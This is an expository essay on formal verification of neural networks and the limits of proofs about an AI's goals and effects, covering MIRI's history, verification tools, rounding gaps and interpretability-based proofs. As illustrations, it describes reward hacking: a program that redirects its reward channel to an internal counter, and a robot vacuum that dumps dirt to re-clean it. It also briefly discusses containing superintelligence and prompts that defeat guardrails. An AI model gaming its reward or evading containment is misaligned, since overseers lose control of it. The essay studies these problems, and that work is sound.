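# From proofs about computation to claims about an AI's goals and its effects in the world

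## What is the question, and where did it come from?

Formal verification means giving a machine-checkable mathematical proof that a program or neural network satisfies a stated property on every input in a stated set. Engineers use it on processors and parts of operating systems, where bugs are expensive and tests can cover only a small fraction of the possible cases. For about twenty years, some people who worry about very capable AI have wanted to use it on AI too. But they usually want to know what the system is trying to do and what will happen outside the computer when it acts, and no theorem about a computation settles either matter by itself. Such conclusions need additional premises, and the question is which ones and how well they can be supported.

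### A network that fits on one line

A neural network is a function made of simple arithmetic. Each unit takes some numbers, multiplies each by a stored number (a weight), adds the products and a fixed offset, applies a simple curve to the total, and passes the result on. Before training, the weights are mostly random. Training runs examples through the network and shifts the weights slightly after each error until the answers are mostly right. The trained network works, but hardly anyone can say how. For example, Nesterov (2026) writes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that anybody can now train a network that beats a chess grandmaster, but no human can look at its matrices (grids of weights) and say which insight about chess wins the game.

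A mechanical mouse makes a more manageable example. It has one sensor, which compares the smell of cheese on its two sides and gives a number x between −1 and 1, positive when the smell is stronger on the right. From x the network computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x − 0.5)

and the mouse turns right if y is positive and left if y is negative. ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is the simple curve: ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If the sensor gives 0.8, the four terms are 0.8, 0.3, 0 and 0, so y is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the mouse turns right. If the sensor gives −0.2, only the third term is above zero, y is −0.2 and the mouse turns left. Between −0.5 and 0.5, in fact, y simply equals x, and further out it stays at −0.5 or 0.5.

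Twelve numbers completely determine this network. Each of its four units has a weight on x (1 or −1), an offset (0 or −0.5) and an output weight (1 or −1). The network computes the same function whether a person chose these numbers by hand or training produced them.

### Proofs and specifications

A formal proof is a list of statements. In the definition that Nesterov credits to the mathematician David Hilbert, each statement must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier ones by a single rule, which lets you add B if the list already contains A and "if A then B". For example, if a proof about the mouse contains "x is greater than 0" and "if x is greater than 0, then ReLU(−x) is 0", you can add "ReLU(−x) is 0". Mathematicians hardly ever write proofs this way, but computers can. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that checks each line and rejects the proof if any line breaks the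 rules.

This is why a long proof can be as trustworthy as a short one. If each step of an ordinary argument has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that every step is right is about 99 per cent after ten steps and about 1 in 22,000 after ten thousand. The steps of a checked proof do not each add a new chance of error, because every line holds if the axioms hold and the checker works. Some doubt remains about the axioms, the checker and the hardware it runs on, but that doubt barely depends on the length of the proof.

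The specification is the exact formula that a proof establishes. For the mouse, it might be that y is greater than 0 whenever x is greater than 0 and at most 1. The requirement is what people want to be true in the world, in this case that the mouse gets to the cheese, and it doesn't mention x or y.

A proof about an agent's behaviour can be correct even when that behaviour doesn't achieve what people wanted. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. A proof that no robot could collect more dirt would be correct, but the floor would be no cleaner. The paper describes a typical theorem about an agent as a conditional stating that if the surroundings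 satisfy φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ. Such a theorem can fail to ensure a good result because φ is false in the real world, or because ψ is the wrong requirement. Nobody can verify that ψ is desirable, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition to check it against.

### Four kinds of claim

Here are four sentences about the mouse. They sound as if each led on to the next.

1. About the numbers: whenever x is above 0, the formula gives a y above 0.
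2. About outputs: whenever the sensor reads above 0, the machine sends its wheels the command to turn right.
3. About effects in the world: the mouse gets to the cheese.
4. About goals: the mouse is trying to get to the cheese.

The formula is about real numbers, but a chip keeps only a limited number of digits. A chip that rounded everything to one decimal place would turn a reading of 0.04 into 0 and send no command, while the theorem about the formula stayed true. So the claim about outputs also assumes that the machine computes the formula closely enough and that its wiring turns a positive y into "right". The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same point about large models, whose arithmetic is also rounded, and adds that even a small one, with a few billion weights, is far too big for present verification tools to handle usefully.

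Even if all the commands are correct, whether the mouse reaches the cheese still depends on the room. The smell has to be stronger on the side where the cheese is, which a draught can reverse. The wheels also have to grip, and there must be no glass in the way. Each of these is a bridging assumption, an unproved statement that ties a quantity in the formal model (here x or y) to something outside it. The weights contain no information about draughts, so further work on the network would not show whether these assumptions hold.

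Suppose the mouse always reaches the cheese. That alone doesn't show that it is trying to. A marble released in a bowl always reaches the bottom, and few people would say it was trying to. The mouse's behaviour also fits a different goal, which is to even out the smell on its two sides. If there are equal pieces of cheese to its left and right, x is 0, so y is 0 and the mouse doesn't turn towards either. It would then have balanced the smell but failed to get the cheese. To infer a goal from the mouse's arrivals, we need an account of what having a goal consists in and a reason to think that these twelve numbers meet it.

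A claim about an AI's goals does not imply the claims about its outputs and effects, either. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, gives an example in which developers place a component inside a larger agent. The component can emit only two symbols, one meaning that it will choose a good action and the other that it will choose a bad one. The developers build it to always emit "good" and can easily prove that it does, so the agent has provably good intentions. But the proof does not show that the agent will act well, because everything the agent does depends on the machinery around the component. Jilk also points out that working back from good consequences to good actions requires a model of the world, including the people in it, and that the available models of people are much worse than those of physics.

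### From "provable" to "No"

The wish to prove things about an AI's goals took a definite form in a 2005 mailing-list message by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). The message, *Technical definitions of FAI* (Yudkowsky, 2005), uses "FAI" for friendly AI. It proposed that, for a program that improves its own code, "friendliness" should mean an invariant, a property that the program provably keeps through every change. The same message contains the main objection. A program might have the provable invariant that it maximises its "reward channel", by which its builders mean a big green button, and then alter the channel to refer to a counter inside itself. The program would still satisfy the theorem, but Yudkowsky wrote that "you would have proved something unhelpful".

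Yudkowsky split the task into four problems: finding a class of provable invariants, building a self-improving program that proves it keeps to one, translating a human intention into an invariant, and intending something good. The first two concern code. Yudkowsky hoped for a translation framework that the AI itself could check, with perhaps 90 per cent probability instead of near-certainty, but admitted he did not yet know how to build it.

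Others on the list had more ordinary bugs in mind. In *Formal Verification of Functional Programs*, Goertzel (2005) argued that verification looked like a prerequisite for safe AGI (artificial general intelligence), since without it a software error could keep a supposedly friendly design from being friendly. Later that September, Yudkowsky wrote the remark about long proofs, which is preserved in a footnote to MIRI's October 2013 post *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. On this view, proofs matter because ten thousand steps are as reliable as ten, with "no independent sources of failure". They don't provide certainty, since the axioms might be inconsistent.

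If each rewrite by a self-modifying program carries a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the program's goals, then over a million rewrites the chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent. Yudkowsky took the processor industry as his model. No known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided within the age of the universe, but a machine can verify the whole design when people supply the intermediate results. He hoped that an AI able to reason at least as well as a human mathematician could do the same for its own rewrites.

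By 2013 MIRI was trying to avoid the phrase "provably friendly". It explained why in a post about cryptography, where the phrase "provable security" had misled people for decades. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking a certain encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number, but nobody had proved that factoring is hard. The formal definition of security also left out a much easier attack, discovered soon afterwards, in which the attacker tricks the user into decrypting a chosen message. The security proof for another scheme, a digital signature published in 2007, contained an error that reviewers missed. MIRI concluded that nobody can be completely sure that a specification captures everything people care about or that a complex proof is free of mistakes, and that friendliness would be harder to specify than security.

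Yet the post concludes that proof is necessary: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." It gives little argument for this beyond the complexity of the task. If a program rewrites itself repeatedly and each rewrite carries a separate risk, the risks compound, which would support the claim, but that is one kind of AI among many. MIRI also did not expect to verify a whole system, and suggested that only a top layer of control might need to be suitable for proof.

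Jilk thought that even the vocabulary did harm. Words such as "guarantee" and "ensure" had no place in talk about the safety of general AI, Jilk argued, partly because no single procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will always keep to a given set of rules. (That result leaves room for a proof about one particular agent, worked out by hand.)

Yudkowsky's own standard fell a long way. His June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, of which MIRI hosts a later version, does not ask for "provable" alignment and says that a powerful AGI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people would be acceptable. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online material answers the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* with "No." The explanation given is that a proof that a superintelligence will be good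 is probably impossible even in principle, because a proof about behaviour in the world depends on being right about the world. Einstein is quoted there on the laws of mathematics: "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality". The rowhammer attack, in which a program changes a memory cell without writing to it, is an existing example of this problem in computers. On this account, society may take justified risks, but building superintelligence now is not one of them, because the likely outcome is disaster.

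So the demand for proof has gone, though part of the contrast comes from a change of subject. According to MIRI's footnote, Yudkowsky had meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, whereas the answer "No" is about its behaviour in the physical world. Someone can think it impossible to prove that an AI will behave well and still want proofs about its code. The systems in question also changed, from a program that Yudkowsky in 2005 pictured people designing with proofs in mind to the trained networks of 2022, which the essay calls "giant inscrutable matrices". Yudkowsky still denied that mathematics could make anyone certain about the world, and still expected a very powerful AI built on present understanding to go wrong.

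Meanwhile, proving programs correct has come to take far less labour. The proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, covered about 7,500 lines of code and took an average of six people more than five years, according to a 2009 report quoted in Schneier's *Proving a Computer Program's Correctness*. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a Microsoft team that used language models to produce over 100,000 lines of machine-checked proof in weeks, and a researcher who finished a 39,000-line proof with AI assistants in less than a month. These figures are for lines of proof and the seL4 figure is for lines of code, so the ratio means little, but the drop in labour is clear. The deductive skill that Yudkowsky hoped for in 2005 now largely exists.

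Specifications have not kept pace. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that translations from plain language into formal specifications are usually well formed but much less often capture the intended meaning, so a proof based on them may give false assurance. This is the third of Yudkowsky's problems, and it is still open. Even so, Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that Jacob Tsimerman has started an institute to quantify the risks of AI. The new Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) wants safety properties to be specified in advance, with guarantees that people can analyse before deployment. Its model is cryptography, the field from which MIRI took its warnings.

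There are two approaches to getting from the computation to what people want to know. The first leaves the AI's goals aside, builds a mathematical model of its surroundings and tries to prove that its actions keep those surroundings within acceptable bounds. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue for this in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They say people can require a safety proof for each action an AI recommends, even when the AI is inscrutable, and can check the proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. The later proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" takes the same approach. The second approach models the system as an agent with beliefs and goals, and tries to show from the computation what those goals are. *AGI Ruin* describes two obstacles to this. Nobody knows how to verify that a trained system has a particular inner property, or how to make its goals refer to things in the environment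 and not just to its own inputs. For the mouse, the first approach means describing how smell spreads through a room and how the wheels move the body. The second means finding something in twelve numbers that can reasonably be called a goal, and then showing that the goal is about cheese.

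## What can be proved about the numbers inside a trained network?

Nearly every theorem about a neural network has the form "for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) has property P", where f is the function the network computes. For the mouse, f turns x into y. If X is the set of readings from 0.2 to 1 and P is "greater than 0", the theorem is that y is positive, so the mouse turns right, whenever the smell is clearly stronger on the right. This is an open-loop property, which means that it covers a single run of the network and does not cover how the output affects the next input.

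Tests can't prove a claim about every input between 0.2 and 1, because that range contains infinitely many real numbers. A verifier, a program that looks for such proofs, therefore works on whole ranges of inputs at once.

### Bounding and splitting

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which calculates a range for each value in the network instead of a single number. If x is between 0.2 and 1, so is ReLU(x). The input to the second unit, x − 0.5, is between −0.3 and 0.5, so its output is between 0 and 0.5. The other two units receive negative numbers and output 0. Therefore y is at least 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and at most 1. That range includes negative numbers, so the proof fails, although the claim is true. For y to equal −0.3, x would have to be 0.2 in the first unit and 1 in the second, but interval arithmetic does not account for both units receiving the same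 x.

Splitting the range at 0.5 fixes this, because every ReLU is linear on each piece and ordinary algebra gives the exact answer. Below 0.5 the second unit gives 0, so y = x, which lies between 0.2 and 0.5. From 0.5 upwards the second unit gives x − 0.5, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. So y always lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and the mouse turns right. Interval arithmetic would not be enough even after the split, because on the upper piece it gives only "between 0 and 1", which doesn't prove that y is greater than 0.

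Most current tools bound each ReLU with straight lines. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the usual version, CROWN. If the input z to a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least λz for any slope λ from 0 to 1. Both bounds are still functions of x. In the mouse's second unit, l is −0.3 and u is 0.5, so the upper bound is 0.625(x − 0.2). Then y is at least x − 0.625(x − 0.2) = 0.375x + 0.125. This is at least 0.2 when x is at least 0.2, which proves the claim without any splitting.

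Lines can be too loose to prove a true property. For any x from −1 to 1, y never exceeds 0.5, but each of the four ReLUs can be on or off in that range, and the best lines of this kind prove only that y is at most 0.875. Bounding alone would therefore end in "unknown". A verifier then uses branch-and-bound: it picks a unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, computes new bounds in each, and repeats this until it has proved every case or found an input that violates the property. On a ReLU network, branch-and-bound always ends in a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time.

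### How large a network?

The difficulty is time, because n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. The mouse has 16, but only four occur as x runs from −1 to 1. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the usual case may be easier than the worst. The team proved several properties of prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations, because the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. Earlier dedicated tools had managed 10 to 20 ReLUs.

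Bounds get worse with depth, because loose bounds in one layer become looser in the next. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw this when they used interval arithmetic for some of the inner bounds. The final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 units, and by up to 792 in one with six layers. They were still correct, but too loose to prove much.

The field compares its tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools and 3,618 problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The largest network entered is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of the problems about it allow only a single pixel to change. Entering a network is far from verifying it, and a better guide to the difficulty is a trial on six smaller image classifiers trained specifically to make robustness provable.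 Each problem in the trial was to determine whether a slight change to the pixels could change the label. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and ran out of time on 2,994, including 14 per cent of those for one network.

Training for provability also reduces accuracy. When the permitted change was 8/255 of the brightness range, the classifiers labelled only about 58 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and the tool could prove the label correct and stable for about 35 per cent.

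The tools are further behind on transformers, the architecture that language models use. The two transformers in the competition's dedicated benchmark have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, because the proposers shrank them to make them tractable. Memory is one limit, since a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work over two graphics processors. One of their schemes halved the peak memory on each processor, and another, which left the bounds exactly unchanged, cut it by 34 to 39 per cent. But once branch-and-bound starts, the slopes of all those lines take up more memory than the weights. More processors will let these methods handle larger networks, but they won't change how the number of cases grows.

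AI has made verifiers easier to write. Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up in 2026, was developed over two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Verifiers have bugs whether people or AI write them, and the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Some verifiers therefore output a proof that a separate program can check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) says that such a proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so checking it independently doesn't avoid the problem of size.

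### The arithmetic that actually runs

Most of these proofs are about real numbers, whereas a network usually runs in 32-bit floating point (float32), which keeps about seven significant digits. Float32 cannot store 16,777,217, so 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the software and the chip.

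Rounding can also break a property that holds for the formula. SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as x increases. But in float32 it returns 0.9375 at 15 and a slightly smaller number at about 15.000003, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Verifying the actual code could avoid this problem, so they ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers were right on 11 per cent, wrong on 3 per cent, and gave no verdict on the rest.

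Rounding has caused problems for the competition as well. Until this year it accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only approximately, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The organisers now require the input to meet its constraints exactly, and they run the network themselves in a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that the result in a case very close to the boundary can still depend on how the network is run.

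Rounding is only one way for a proof and a running system to come apart. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, list four:

1. People train a network in one program and export it to another format for the verifier, and the exported version may behave differently.
2. The proof assumes real arithmetic. George and colleagues cite Szász and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that a verifier can be sound for the real-valued model and unsound for the deployed network.
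3. The certificate covers only part of what runs. Some scientific applications, for example, also use the network's derivatives.
4. Ordinary programming mistakes, such as a wrong image border or a mask on the wrong words, change which function the proof is about. The certificate is then valid for the wrong computation.

TorchLean tries to close these gaps by defining the network once, inside the proof checker Lean, and using that definition to run, train and verify it. An outside verifier can still do the hard search, but Lean checks the certificate it returns. TorchLean does not verify the fast routines on the graphics processor or the outside programs that supply bounds for functions such as the exponential. Both are explicit interfaces, so someone who relies on the theorem knows which parts they still have to trust.

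### Networks written to be proved

For the mouse, floating point makes the proof easier. There are only about 20 million float32 numbers from 0.2 to 1, so a computer can try every one. If y is positive each time, that is a complete proof for the machine and order of operations used.

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) took this idea much further in *Spec2Weights*. They studied 15 small networks whose weights a language model had written directly from plain-language descriptions, without training. They certified 12 as exactly right on every input in a stated domain, each in about a minute or less. One of the 12, which gives the day of the week, first needed a correction because the language model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, which made every answer off by a day.

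The method first checks whether rounding can be ruled out. Float32 can store every intermediate sum in a unit exactly if all the numbers entering the unit are whole multiples of some small binary fraction, and the absolute values of the terms it adds never total more than 2²⁴ (16,777,216) times that fraction. The order of the additions then makes no difference, and a check on one machine holds for every machine that does standard float32 arithmetic. Hand-written weights tend to be small whole numbers or short binary fractions, so most of these networks meet both conditions. For the others, Bhattacharjee and colleagues bounded the rounding error and showed it was too small to change the answer.

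The remaining step is to cover every possible input. A network that does 8-bit arithmetic has 327,680 inputs, and trying them all took 4.5 seconds. A network that checks 16-digit card numbers has 10¹⁶, far too many to try one by one. But each digit only adds something to a few running totals, so it was enough to follow the 145 states those totals can reach, which took a tenth of a second.

The certificates also give the exact point at which a network stops working. The network that finds shortest paths is correct if and only if the distance is at most 4,096. On a path with steps of length 5, it should therefore first fail at step 820, and it did.

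To see whether this depended on the choice of tasks, they generated 30 new specifications and gave each to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5. Of the first attempts, 25 were provably exact. The other five computed taxes and came within 11 cents of the correct amount at every whole dollar.

These results are possible because each task already has an exact rule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues admit that an ordinary program would be simpler than a network for implementing such a rule on its own. Hardly anyone can write down an exact rule for the tasks people train large networks to do.

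### What undecidability rules out

Some people think proofs about AI are hopeless for a more basic reason. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) makes the corresponding argument about harm. Suppose a procedure could tell, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program T, we can write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T finishes. The procedure would therefore tell us whether any given program finishes, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that.

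The proof is correct, but as *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes, it holds only for arbitrary programs. Like the limit that Jilk described, it leaves room for a proof about one particular program. Such a proof is often easy. For example, a program that prints "2" and stops harms nobody. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to simulate every possible program, with the state of the world as its input. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but think that a machine under such restrictions couldn't help with epidemics or poverty. That may be true, but it is a guess about what useful machines need and doesn't follow from computability theory. It is also possible to prove some things about a system that can run any program. The operating-system core seL4, for example, has been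 verified, and it runs whatever programs people give it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which extends the argument to systems that modify themselves, accepts that whether a particular system falls into the gap is an empirical question.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines what a gatekeeper can do when it must approve programs written by an AI. If the rule is "never open the safe", running a program long enough will expose any violation, but no method of checking evidence can clear every safe program. For example, a program might search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. Approving that program requires proving Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open. If the rule covers only the first T steps, every case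 is decidable, but in the worst case any checker that is always right takes about as long as running the program. Such obstacles were rare among 2.2 million random programs, and producing them reliably takes an adversary. Pérez-Acle proposes that, instead of judging every program, the gatekeeper use a checkable list that includes all the programs it must admit and none that it must refuse.

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a different impossibility proof. The proof doesn't establish the announcement's claim that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every malicious prompt. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length, an infinite set of banned prompts, and a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. For a banned prompt x and a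 large n, the checker can never accept the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n". If it did accept a proof of this for some x, a short program could search through all proofs, find that one and print x. The program would need only about log n bits to store n, plus a fixed number for the rest, so it would be shorter than n and the statement would be false.

This is a version of a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter can work without that information. The theorem would apply even to a filter that blocks everything, and that filter would stop every banned prompt. Oddly, the proof also relies on a perfect filter, because Vassilev's search program goes through the banned prompts by length and so needs a procedure for telling which prompts are banned. A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the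 length of prompts, but it uses the same statement about compression. Vassilev's practical advice, to keep looking for new attacks and fixing them, still seems right because attackers keep succeeding, which Vassilev also documents.

None of these results applies to a fixed network with a bounded set of inputs. A ReLU network has finitely many on-off combinations, and within each one, standard algorithms can answer the question by solving linear inequalities. A network on a chip also has finitely many possible inputs. So the question is decidable, and the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to answer it. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows that the question is undecidable for idealised recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves for an unlimited number of steps. People who build a system can avoid much of the difficulty by limiting its running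 time, training it so that proofs are easier, or refusing to run any component that comes without a proof. This may make the system less capable, as it did with the image classifiers.

### Vectors and scores

Before anyone can verify a property P, someone has to write it as a formula. Bollig points out that nobody knows how to write down when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who did probably wouldn't need a network. Verifiers of image classifiers therefore usually prove robustness, which means that the label with the highest score stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The theorem can be true even if that label is wrong.

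The competition's problems work around this in different ways. In one benchmark, networks generate camera pictures of a car at a requested distance. There is no formula for the distance to a car in a picture, so a second network estimates it, and the property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Another benchmark includes a classifier that should recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. A language model turns each question and several paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and the verifier tries to prove that every point in the smallest box around those lists gets the right label. The proof would not cover a new paraphrase that falls outside the box, and some of the points it would cover may not correspond to any sentence.

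Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified a network that finds genes in DNA of any length, and their theorem is about strings of the letters A, C, G and T. The theorem in the mouse's case is about x and y and has no term for cheese. Likewise, the theorems about the larger networks have no terms for people or goals.

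## Can understanding how a network works make proofs about it affordable?

The simplest way to prove something about a network with finitely many inputs is to run it on all of them. This is feasible for the mouse but not for a language model, because every extra token (a word or piece of a word) multiplies the number of possible prompts by the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

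Choosing the examples carefully doesn't always help either. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) proves this for an idealised transformer. In some cases, a modest number of examples can establish which function the transformer computes, but with one more attention head, the same function can require exponentially many. This result applies to someone who sees only inputs and outputs, and someone who can also inspect the weights has more information.

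In the mouse, for example, the first two units handle positive readings and the other two mirror them for negative ones, so a proof about right turns also covers left turns. Working out such a mechanism from a trained network's weights is called mechanistic interpretability.

### A network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of knowledge shortens proofs about trained transformers. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer, no ReLUs and one attention head, the component that sets how much weight each item in the input gets. There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to check them all. On average the networks got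 99.92 per cent right.

Gross and colleagues set out to prove that a network's accuracy over all these lists is at least some number b. Each proof consists of a program that calculates b from the weights and an argument on paper that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument on paper is short, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and by how that number grows with the size of the network and its vocabulary. They didn't count the time people spend studying the network.

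The networks use a simple mechanism in which the attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the list 10, 10, 10, 12, the 12 therefore gets about 12 times the weight of each 10 and about 80 per cent of the total weight, so the network outputs 12.

The first shortcut needs only part of this description. For the list 50, 7, 20, 31, it uses all the lists that end in 31, have 50 as their largest number and contain at most one other number from the original, such as 50, 7, 7, 31 and 50, 20, 20, 31. Because of the way a single attention head mixes its inputs, a network that gives the right answer for all of these must also give it for 50, 7, 20, 31. The program therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, however long the lists are, and the computation it needs grows with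 the cube of the vocabulary size. Shorter proofs check pairs of numbers instead, by treating parts of the network separately and assuming the worst case for each.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers, best version | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
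| Pairs of numbers, slowest growth in cost | 2 million | 28.3% |

The first shortcut reduced the work about four-million-fold and lost less than five percentage points. The next reduced it only another sixteenfold and lost 25 points. The last proof in the table saves no work at this size and would help only in larger networks.

The averaging trick deals with a problem that also affected interval arithmetic on the mouse, where two worst cases could not happen together. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 when a certain number is odd and 0 when it is even, and another part does the reverse. Together they always add 10, but their separate worst cases sum to 0. If you move the average of the second part into the first before finding the worst cases, they sum to 10.

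Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof methods. Shorter proofs generally relied on more knowledge of the mechanism. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be better for networks that more closely fitted the description of the mechanism.

### Noise

The attention weights come from a product of four matrices. Nearly all of that product is one pattern, in which the weight depends on the size of the number, and this pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next strongest. The description of the mechanism leaves out the remainder, which looks mostly random and does nothing useful. But the remainder isn't zero, so a proof has to show that it is harmless.

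This is hard to do without a lot of computation. If you add a thousand numbers, each of which is 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is typically about 0.3 away from zero. But if you only know that each number is within 0.01 of zero, you have to allow for a total as far away as 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices one by one and assumed that the leftovers combined in the worst way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the theorem became trivial. In this network, they could avoid the problem by multiplying the matrices out. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *40* (2025), Gross explained that when there are nonlinear steps between the matrices, doing so takes about as much computation as running the network on every input.

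### Later proofs

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The team's proof ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and Wu and colleagues could get no useful bound on accuracy from either explanation. So trying to prove something from an explanation can reveal that the explanation is incomplete, even when the proof saves little computation.

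ReLU layers are harder to compress. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, compressed one in a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that each unit in the layer acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the rectangles together approximate the area under the curve, which the network uses to get its answer. This description let them bound the layer's error without trying the inputs. The bound was between 48 and 70 per cent, while the actual error was 3 to 5 per cent.

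In all these cases, people had to find the mechanism and write the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to get a proof automatically, in principle. A crosscoder is a second network trained to describe the activity in all layers of the original network as a combination of a few "features". The proof treats the features as if they acted separately and then bounds the effect of their interactions. The method gives a meaningful bound for a single ReLU layer of a small story-writing model, but not yet for the whole model.

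Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded how far such a description can depart from the layer it describes when someone replaces words with synonyms. They retrained the description of one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, for verification. This reduced the bound by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived the replacements. Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next word changed for 21 per cent of the single-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff had to analyse each layer separately because verifiers can't yet handle the whole model.

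Other work proves that a mechanism stays the same near a particular input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for image models and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) for pretrained transformers. *BlockCert* (2025) covers every block of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Its central theorem, checked in Lean, bounds the total error by multiplying the error from simplifying each block by the most that later blocks could magnify it, then adding the results. If ten later blocks could each double an error, it could grow about a thousandfold. But the errors are measured on test prompts, and the limit on magnification is partly an assumption, so the result is not a proof about every input to TinyLlama.

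### A negative result?

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, considers the 2024 result roughly negative. Dougherty sees it as the last chance to verify trained networks soon enough to matter, and thinks it failed because the proofs required too much computation, with even the best scaling only slightly better than cubically for a toy problem in a toy transformer. Dougherty would rather apply proofs to ordinary software, including code that an AI writes.

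The cube of a 50,000-token vocabulary is about 10¹⁴, roughly the number of operations that brute force took on the toy problem, so the exponent alone doesn't settle the question. A bigger difficulty is that none of the later projects proved a useful bound for a whole language model. Gross doesn't expect compact proofs about deployed models unless people retrain the models to make such proofs easier. Gross too would rather get guarantees about behaviour by proving things about an AI's outputs, such as the code it writes.

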